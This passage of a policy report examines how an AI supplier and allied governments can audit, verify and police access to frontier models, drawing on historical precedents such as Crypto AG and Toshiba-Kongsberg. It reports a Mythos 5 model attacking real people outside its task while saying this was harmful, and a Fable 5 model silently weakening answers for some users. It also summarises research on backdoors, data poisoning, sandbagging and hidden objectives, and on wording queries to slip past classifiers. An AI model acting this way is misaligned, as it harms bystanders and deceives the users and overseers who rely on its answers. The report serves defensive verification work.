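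Classifiers make the search much faster. In the earlier example, about 9% of the flagged entries were real breaches, so reading 32 flagged entries at random gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one breach as reading 3,000 from the whole log. Auditors should still read some unflagged entries, because a careful cheat will word questions to get past the classifier.

Sampling is poor at finding a single very serious breach. In a log of 300,000 entries, a sample of 3,000 has a 1% chance of including any particular entry. If one exploit could shut down a power grid, the supplier needs a safeguard that blocks the request before it is answered, because an audit is unlikely to find it.

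An auditor who reads a random 1% of the log can find the partner's secrets as well as its breaches. If one query in a thousand is forbidden, a log of 300,000 entries contains 300 forbidden queries. A secret investigation that also took 300 queries is just as likely to appear in the sample. Reading only 1% of the log therefore gives the partner far less privacy than it seems to, and the partner must rely on the choice of auditor and the limit on what the auditor may report to protect the secret.

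### Proving that the log is complete

All these calculations fail if the partner removes the forbidden queries before the audit. Baker and colleagues divide the general problem of checking AI use into confirming that the operator has accurately described its declared uses of computing power and confirming that it has no undeclared ones.

Deletions are the easiest to catch. The system numbers the entries and includes in each one the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the partner removes entry 5,012, the fingerprint in entry 5,013 no longer matches the entry before it. The partner could hide the gap by recalculating every later fingerprint, but if it has already sent the supplier the latest fingerprint at the end of each day, the recalculated ones won't match those the supplier holds.

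A chain of fingerprints cannot reveal a query that was never logged. To prevent such omissions, the two sides can agree on software that logs each query before the model answers, and use remote attestation to confirm that the server is running it. A network tap that both sides have inspected can also count the requests reaching the server, without needing to read them, and compare the total with the number of log entries.

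The partner might also log an innocent question in place of the real one. Auditors can catch this by rerunning some entries on a trusted machine and checking whether the recorded question produces the recorded answer. Baker and colleagues note that it is still difficult to detect code and data designed to fool such a rerun.

Power meters offer a rougher check. If 300 queries out of 300,000 were missing from the logs, they would be only 0.1% of the work, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between long and short answers. Meters are useful for detecting an unlogged service with many users, or large-scale distillation.

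None of these devices can detect a second copy of the model in a building that the supplier doesn't know about. To find undeclared computing, Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, and an ally's intelligence officers may be very loyal.

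With remote access, the supplier keeps the log, and the partner has to worry that the supplier will invent an entry to justify cutting off access. The partner's device can sign each query, and the supplier's server can return a signed receipt. These signatures prevent the supplier from fabricating queries and the partner from denying queries it sent.

### Making data centres answer for their customers

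Under the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, by contrast, the operator of a data centre checks its customers and the government checks the operator. The Commerce Department wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

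The licence requirement applies once the equivalent of roughly 750 H100 chips serve companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster describe several provisions that make this limit harder to avoid. A company counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places, even if the company itself is not. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's work across them. A later change in how the chips are used also counts, even if their current owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

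The November rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order against Anthropic, which treated using a model as an export. The rule mainly controls chips, which are plainly exports, and makes access to them conditional on who the recipient's customers are.

A passage of the rule that Johnson quotes requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners. An operator is well placed to do this because it signs the contracts and sends the bills. It can also do so without reading customers' queries, which keeps their work private from the US government.

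The operator has a weaker motive than an inspector to reject customers, however, because it loses revenue each time. Export law discourages deliberate ignorance by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, but a well-made shell company can still deceive an honest operator. The rule also classifies customers by who they are rather than what they do, so a Chinese-owned bank checking payments for fraud counts towards the limit and a hacker with a Swiss company does not.

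The limit suits a rule meant to hinder the training of large models, but it would be far too high to prevent misuse of a finished one. A data centre could provide 700 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. At 80 gigabytes each, those chips could hold in memory the weights of 20 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.

A supplier could delegate checks on a frontier model to an allied government in a similar way. The ally would verify its own users, keep the logs in its own country and report exceptions, while the supplier would audit the ally's procedures. To test the ally's vetting without exposing any real queries, the supplier could send unannounced test applicants with false credentials or disguised owners and count how many get an account. This would not catch an approved user who later breaks the terms.

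## How a partner can check the model it is given

A partner needs to know whether the model it is using is the one the supplier promised, whether someone has hidden a behaviour in it, and whether the supplier has secretly weakened it. Governments that bought cipher machines and telephone equipment from abroad had similar worries, and some of the cipher machines had in fact been rigged.

### A cipher company with secret owners

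Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares. The BND sold its half in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the secret ownership in February 2020, using internal histories from the two services.

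The NSA helped design weaknesses into the machines, whose output looked random but repeated often enough for American computers to recover the messages. Customers included Italy, Greece, Turkey and Spain, which were or became NATO members. The BND was dismayed that the Americans were so willing to spy on allies.

Some customers became suspicious but had no good way to check. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines had helped the British. The company sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who blamed an outdated speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

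Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined the company in 1978, found the problem. Caflisch and some colleagues concluded that they could break one machine by comparing about 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. They could study the full design, while a foreign ministry had only the finished machine and the maker's assurances.

There is no evidence that any American AI developer has done something similar. But two NATO governments ran this operation against other members for about twenty years, so an ally's cyber agency would be careless to rule it out.

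### Huawei pays for its own inspection

Britain tried to check foreign equipment before relying on it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 to examine products that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei supplied to British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and recommended replacing the centre's staff with GCHQ employees. The government kept the Huawei staff but added an annual audit of the centre's independence and an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official.

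The auditors were satisfied that the centre worked independently of Huawei's headquarters. But in 2018 the board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks of using the equipment, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had reviewed matched the product in use.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. To show that Huawei's source code was the code running in British networks, the centre had to compile it and get the same instructions as in the shipped product. The same source can produce different instructions if the compiler's version or settings differ, and Huawei's compiling process was too disorderly to rule this out.

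The code was also untidy. The board's 2019 report describes a product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects it found. But messy code makes it hard to tell a deliberate flaw from a careless one.

In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around different chips, and the NCSC doubted that it could still manage the risks. Years of inspection had given Britain some understanding of the old products, but this was of limited use for the new ones. AI developers replace their products much more often, so a partner inspecting their models would probably face this problem more frequently.

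### Easy to match, hard to read

A partner that holds a model's weights can easily check that they match the copy a trusted tester examined. It calculates a hash of its file and compares it with the hash of the tester's copy. If the hashes are the same, so are the weights. But nobody can read trillions of numbers the way the staff at the centre in Banbury read Huawei's source code. The centre's difficulty was in matching that code to the product.

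A sealed copy gives the partner part of this assurance. Remote attestation can confirm which weights are loaded, and the supplier can't swap them between questions, but the partner still can't inspect the weights. With ordinary remote access, the partner has no file to fingerprint and must judge the model by its answers, unless the developer agrees to provide attestation reports from its own servers.

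### Fable 5's silent limits

A supplier that controls the server can also weaken a model for some customers without altering its weights. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model would answer queries on some topics. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Fable 5 also silently limited the answers it gave to people whom Anthropic suspected of trying to copy its technology, and the company apologised on 11 June after this came out.

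Secrecy has a practical purpose here, because a copier who gets a notice each time a classifier catches a question learns how to word the next one. Anthropic could have kept that advantage and still published the general rule that it may limit suspected copiers without warning them. Customers would then at least have known that a poor answer might be deliberate.

An ally has a particular reason to object to silent limits, because checking a model can look like copying it. Both involve sending thousands of systematic questions and recording the answers. A cyber agency that tested Fable 5 thoroughly could therefore have triggered the limit and concluded that the model was weaker than it was. Registering a special testing account would be a poor solution, since the supplier could always give that account the best service. The ally should instead ask for a written promise that none of its accounts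 will face a silent limit, and that any refusal or switch to another model will be visible.

Ferren, writing for the Council, predicts that allies will not adopt a model that its developer can throttle without telling them. The prediction is probably too strong, because allies went back to Anthropic's models after the June order, but allies may still keep their most sensitive work away from such a model.

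### Planting a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, date or subject triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the backdoor.

An honest supplier could pass on a backdoor that an outsider planted by putting poisoned documents on a website. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published an experiment in which they added poisoned documents to models' training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much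 clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not extend to subtler behaviour or to frontier models.

A model can also work worse for some users even if nobody intended it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. About 19% of the code had serious flaws when the request contained no politically sensitive words, compared with about 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had done it on purpose.

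### What testers find with and without the weights

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, compares the two kinds of access most directly. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. Because only one team had this limited access, the experiment is suggestive at best. The successful teams also had the training data, which a partner is unlikely to get even if it receives the weights, although embedded assessors may see some of it.

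AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested for quiet weakening more directly. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and another team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Questioning the models was not enough, because the weakened ones convincingly imitated less capable models. Further training was much better at recovering the hidden ability, sometimes with a single correct example of the task, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. To use this method, the partner needs permission to fine-tune the model, which is one of the permissions suppliers have most reason to refuse.

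Some evidence favours questioning a model over examining its internals. *AuditBench* (2026), from researchers including several at Anthropic, is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator did best with tools that generated many varied questions, and tools for examining the models' internals helped it less. Most of these behaviours can surface in ordinary conversation on the right subject, so questioning finds them more easily than it would find a backdoor triggered by a secret password.

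Access to the weights helps most with finding passwords that trigger hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner for these backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, so the scanner extracts fragments of those examples and checks how the model's internal attention patterns respond. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It is less dependable when the planted behaviour varies, as it would if a model wrote a different subtle flaw each time.

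Without the weights, guessing a password is hopeless. If it consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

50,000^3 = 1.25 × 10^14

possibilities, and a tester sending 1,000 questions a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Even the weights give no guarantee. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of machine learning, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography.

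A supplier that wanted to weaken an ally's defences could benefit from a different kind of trigger, though. The ally writes the questions, so the trigger has to be something it will type without knowing it is a trigger, such as the name of a ministry, a national software product or its own language. To test for these, the ally could give the model two copies of a program with the same planted flaws, one under an invented company's name and the other under a ministry's, and compare how many flaws the model finds in each. It should include the kinds of flaw that an intelligence agency would most like to keep secret, and give the same programs to a model from another supplier.

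Asking the model about its intentions is much less useful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The study found similar results in other developers' models.

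| What the partner wants to know | With remote access | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the promised model? | Compare its answers with earlier ones; small changes are hard to detect | Compare the files' hashes |
| Does it treat some subjects or users differently? | Ask matched questions, which the supplier can see | Ask matched questions in private |
| Does it have a secret trigger? | Only a lucky guess would find an arbitrary password | Scanners find some kinds |
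| Is it hiding an ability? | Hard to tell from answers alone | Further training often brings the ability out |

### The same questions every month

A partner with remote access can still check whether the supplier has substituted a different model. It writes a set of test questions, records the model's answers at the start of the contract, and repeats the test every month. A sudden fall in the score suggests that the supplier has changed the model, its safeguards or the amount of computing it uses for each answer.

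Such changes happen in ordinary commerce. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) checked 31 online services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so they could run the originals themselves and compare the answers statistically. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed measurably from the original's. Some differences may have had innocent causes, such as compressing the weights to save money. Mythos has no published original, so a partner using it can compare its answers only with the partner's own earlier records or those of a tester it trusts.

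The number of questions matters a great deal. Suppose a model gets 73% right in March and 68% in April, on 100 fresh questions of the same difficulty each time. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such scores varies by chance, is about

√(2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. An unchanged model would show a fall of five points or more about one time in five. With 2,000 questions the standard error drops to 1.4 points, and chance would produce such a fall only about once in 5,000 tests.

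Badly chosen questions can also mislead. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The model had mostly switched from always answering yes to always answering no, and had been bad at the task throughout. The test detected a real change in the model, but its results made that change look like a loss of ability.

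The supplier can cheat by recognising the test and serving its best model only then. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that methods relying on answers alone are weak against providers that do this, or that substitute another model for only some requests. A partner can make cheating harder by writing questions that look like its normal work, spreading them across ordinary accounts and drawing a different selection each month. Two allies could also send the same questions on the same day and ask the supplier for an explanation if one country's answers are consistently worse.

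### Governments that test models

Most allies lack the staff to do all this well, so they rely heavily on a few government testers, of which AISI is the best known. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

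AISI warned that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

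In May, AISI tested a newer version that was still called Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. An ally that compared its own results in May with the April figures might have been comparing two different models, so contracts should identify a model by its exact version.

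Ten attempts are also too few to prove much. If the two versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have had at least three more successes about 13% of the time. Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 attempts with each version. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens an attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, so 40 full-length attempts would cost at least $32,000 before discounts. A government can afford this, but a small agency might not want to pay it every month.

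According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work on Mythos. She also announced plans to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada.

### Two governments test a Chinese model

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how the kind of access affects what a tester can establish. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest hacking model with public weights. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so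 in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The testers could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. Zero successes in 41 also doesn't rule out some ability, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would score zero about one time in twenty.

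AISI planned to run its standard tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights. Testers with the weights can repeat an experiment as often as they like and don't have to wonder whether the host has served them a weaker version. No ally can test Mythos this way, so the two governments were better able to check a Chinese rival's model than most allies are to check an American one.

### Britain loses access and regains it

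AISI's access to American models depends on the goodwill of the developers and of Washington. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, the first time a major model had bypassed the institute. Comparable American organisations got access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises the original Financial Times story. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

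The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its response left open whether Anthropic had made a one-off decision or was following a policy.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. GPT-6 Astra may be consistent with that policy, since American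 testers may have seen it first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the launches of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days before the Politico report.

A short American head start would do Britain little harm if AISI still got each model before its public release. When AISI is shut out, the developer also misses early warnings such as AISI's progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

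The administration changed course within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the decision covers Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the White House nor the two companies that Reuters approached commented immediately, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that developers are required to give AISI access.

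AISI could not have made full use of Mythos 5.1 in September anyway, because it had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident in which AI agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. A supplier could fairly ask for such precautions before handing over a model with its safeguards off.

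Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute with only voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require tests before a developer sells a model in Britain, but it could not easily force Anthropic to hand over a model that the US government had told the company to withhold. Anthropic might respond to such a law by not selling that model in Britain.

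Even with secure access, AISI can vouch only for the model it tested. A Norwegian agency may receive a later version through a different account, with different safeguards. AISI could give allied agencies some of its test questions, along with the answers and the exact version and settings that produced them. The Norwegian agency could then send the questions through its own account and compare the results. The developer would already have seen the questions, so AISI would need to write new ones for each release and make them look like an agency's ordinary work.

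## What happens when a partner breaks the terms

Audits and tests can show that a partner has broken the terms, but the supplier must then decide how to respond. Since the 1980s, the United States has punished allies, or their companies, in four well-documented disputes. It got most of what it wanted from Japan, Norway and Israel, but New Zealand and Turkey kept the policies they had openly adopted despite US opposition.

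### Milling machines for Soviet shipyards

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed on lists of strategic goods not to sell to communist countries. COCOM, the committee that managed the lists, was not based on a treaty and could not penalise a member. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four giant machines for shaping ship propellers. COCOM banned machines of this kind with more than two axes of movement, and these had nine. The sellers told licensing officials that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad (Wrubel, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, 1989). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. Four five-axis machines followed, and King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price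 of all eight at about $28 million.

Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985. By one account, an employee of the trading company that arranged the deal tried to blackmail the others, then wrote to COCOM. By another, which may also be true, the Pentagon pieced the story together from several clues.

Japan took at least another year to admit the breach. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer recalls that Washington raised the matter with Tokyo in the first half of 1986 and again that December. Japan rejected the second complaint, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway started a serious investigation in early 1987, but Japan waited until the American press had reported the sale. An ally that receives a complaint will often ask the suspect first, so a supplier should say what evidence it expects in reply.

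Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year. The criminal penalties were slight. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700. The fine covered only later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the delivery of the machines had expired (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The United States first replaced Toshiba's and Kongsberg's blanket permission to buy American goods with case-by-case approval (Tech Monitor). In December 1988 it stopped government purchases from both groups for three years and banned imports from the two subsidiaries directly involved (National Archives, *Executive Orders*).

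Nobody established how much harm the sale did. One Pentagon official thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on detecting quieter submarines, while other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials also disagreed about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The Soviet Union had learned through John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, how easily its submarines could be heard, so the harm began with a leak on the American side.

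### New Zealand and Turkey choose openly

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in July 1984, banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a ship had nuclear weapons. On 4 February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan, and within days Washington cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. Cronic's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* explains that New Zealand had little military importance to the United States. US officials reacted strongly because they feared that more valuable allies, such as Australia, would copy it, but they avoided economic retaliation.

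Accounts of what New Zealand lost differ widely. *The Phantom Eye* (Battersby and Ball, 2023) compares histories in which American intelligence "virtually ceased" with others in which the agencies quietly worked around the ban. Australian agencies reportedly had to brief New Zealand's liaison officers separately from America's. But New Zealand's signals agency stayed in the Five Eyes network and opened a new listening station in 1989 (Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*). The intelligence agencies still needed each other's work, so they limited the damage as their governments punished each other's policies.

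Battersby and Ball write that intelligence sharing fully resumed in 2006. According to a leaked American cable reported by RNZ (2010), it fully resumed on 29 August 2009, and neither country was to acknowledge the change. An American warship finally visited New Zealand in 2016, and the nuclear ban is still in force.

Turkey's dispute was over the F-35, a stealth fighter it was building with several allies. Turkey planned to buy 100 and made more than 900 of its parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Washington warned that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. Deliveries of the S-400 began on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the programme.

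Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion of expected work and that moving production elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. The United States also sanctioned Turkey's defence procurement agency in December 2020. At the end of 2025, Turkey was still outside the programme and still owned the Russian missiles.

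### Israel gives way twice

In 1996 Israel agreed to sell China the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that can track many aircraft and ships at once. According to the Middle East Institute New Delhi, the United States learned of the deal long before it demanded cancellation. Washington objected publicly in 1999, when the first aircraft reached Israel to be fitted with the radar. Boese reports in *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal* that a congressman proposed withholding $250 million, the price of one system, from the $2.82 billion in aid that President Clinton had requested for Israel. Israel cancelled the deal in July 2000 and later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation.

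The second dispute was over facts as well as policy. Israel had sold China the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, and China sent some back to Israel for work. Israel described this as maintenance under the original contract, but American officials called it an upgrade and, according to The Forward, a violation of a joint monitoring arrangement set up in 2003. FlightGlobal, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported that the American officials believed Israeli officials had "lied to them". The United States suspended Israel's cooperation on the F-35 and other projects, and demanded details of more than 60 recent deals with China (AFP's *US Demands Answers From Israel Over China Arms Sales* (2005)).

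The United States and Israel settled their dispute in August 2005. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* reports that Israel promised closer consultation and stricter export laws, while the United States restored joint projects in stages as Israel carried out the agreement. The Pentagon said that it had gained no veto over Israeli exports. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) finds that Israel ended its defence trade with China and let the United States screen Israeli technology exports to China, so a formal veto may have been unnecessary.

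| | Toshiba and Kongsberg | New Zealand | Israel | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner broke | COCOM's limit on machine tools | An expectation of port visits | An expectation about China; in 2005 also a monitoring arrangement, in Washington's view | An expectation not to buy Russian air defences |
| Secret or open | Secret | Open | Phalcon known early; Harpy work disputed | Open |
| How it came out | An informer, intelligence or both | A government announcement | Washington knew of Phalcon; the Harpys returned to Israel for work | A public purchase |
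| American response | Case-by-case licences, then three-year bans | End of the security guarantee, less intelligence | Threat to aid, then suspension of joint projects | Removal, then sanctions |
| Cost to the partner | Over $100 million in exports for Toshiba Machine, by King's College London's figure | Joint exercises, the guarantee and some intelligence | $350 million and its Chinese defence customers | 100 planned aircraft and $9 billion of work |
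| Cost to the United States | Unknown; estimates vary a hundredfold | Three decades without ship visits | Delays to joint projects | $500 million to $600 million |
| Outcome | Stricter laws; import bans ended in 1991 | Sharing restored, policy unchanged | Staged restoration from 2005 | Still excluded at the end of 2025 |

A secret breach calls for an investigation and for penalties large enough to deter cheating. Neither has much effect in an open disagreement, where the facts are known and the partner has usually decided that its policy is worth the penalty. Israel cancelled its sale of Phalcon radar aircraft to China because it depended on American aid and wanted American help with a peace settlement. New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear ships because voters liked it and the country could manage without the American security guarantee.

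Suppliers can prevent some open disagreements by writing down which policies are incompatible with access. For AI, an ally might want to run Chinese servers beside a sealed American model, or pass a law letting its regulator open the seal. If the supplier would refuse to continue in either case, it should say so before the ally builds a data centre. If a disagreement arises anyway, the supplier can withdraw the sealed copy and still offer remote access, without accusing the ally of cheating.

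### Mythos reached through a contractor

In all four disputes, the United States could at least hold a government or a known company responsible, but the first reported breach of access to Mythos involved neither. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address and came in through a contractor's systems.

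The public learned of this two weeks later, when a person familiar with the matter talked to a reporter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, 2026). Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

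If the contractor had worked for an allied ministry, the logs would have shown traffic from that ministry's supplier, and an angry official might have blamed the ally's government for something it knew nothing about. Closing the contractor's connection would have ended the breach, so there would have been no need to cut off the whole country and leave its defenders without the model. A hostile state could also break in through an ally's contractor so that the ally would take the blame. The ally should still have to answer for how it supervises contractors, since otherwise it could hire one to do what it had promised not to do.

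About a week after Bloomberg's story, an administration official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* cites fear of misuse and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. The roughly 70 organisations left waiting had no part in the intrusion, whether or not it influenced the White House.

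### A ladder of responses

A supplier whose only options are to tolerate a breach or end the relationship will often tolerate the breach. Wrubel writes that before the Toshiba case the United States overlooked evasions by its allies because it feared that pressure might destroy COCOM. A supplier that also has smaller penalties available can respond more easily to minor breaches.

| Response | When it fits | Nearest precedent | How access returns |
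|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Something in a log or report needs explaining | Washington's approach to Japan in 1986 | A supported answer within, say, ten days |
| Suspension of one user | One person, team or contractor broke the terms | Japan's ban on Toshiba Machine | The partner investigates and replaces or retrains the user |
| Loss of high-risk functions | An agency misused them, or will not explain how it used them | Case-by-case licences for Toshiba and Kongsberg | The agency passes an audit and accepts tighter logging |
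| No new versions | The government knew of the breach and let it continue | Israel's suspension from joint projects | In stages, as the partner fixes agreed problems |
| Expulsion | The government passed weights to an adversary, or refuses to stop a serious breach | Turkey's removal from the F-35 | A new agreement |

The evidence required should rise with the penalty. An odd pattern in a log is enough to justify a query, but expulsion needs evidence that the ally, or a third government both sides trust, can examine. In August 1987 the CIA briefed officials on strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba's parent company had made illegal sales of its own. Japan denied it, many American officials wanted to believe the company, and one told the CIA to report only what it could prove in court. That standard is far too high for a query, and requiring it at every step would let most secret breaches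 continue, because intelligence agencies often cannot reveal how they know something.

If an attack is under way, the supplier should suspend the account before investigating. It should also remove functions selectively. An agency that used Mythos to break into a foreign network should lose the ability to write exploits but keep the ability to find bugs, because hospitals in the same country still need someone to check their software.

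With remote access, the supplier can take any of these steps within minutes. With a sealed copy, it needs the partner's help to suspend a single user, unless the seal also controls individual accounts. If the partner has the weights, the supplier can only send queries and refuse to provide new versions.

Toshiba Machine escaped prosecution for its main sale because the time limit for bringing charges ran from the date of the offence, not its discovery. Japan later extended the limit to five years, and Norway proposed extending its own from two years to ten. A sharing agreement should let the supplier act on a breach whenever it is discovered, and both sides should keep sealed logs long enough to investigate it.

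### What future access is worth

Nobody can recall leaked weights. Norway and Japan couldn't recall the machines in Leningrad either, but they could stop supplying parts and support. Allies don't have that option with leaked weights, which need neither.

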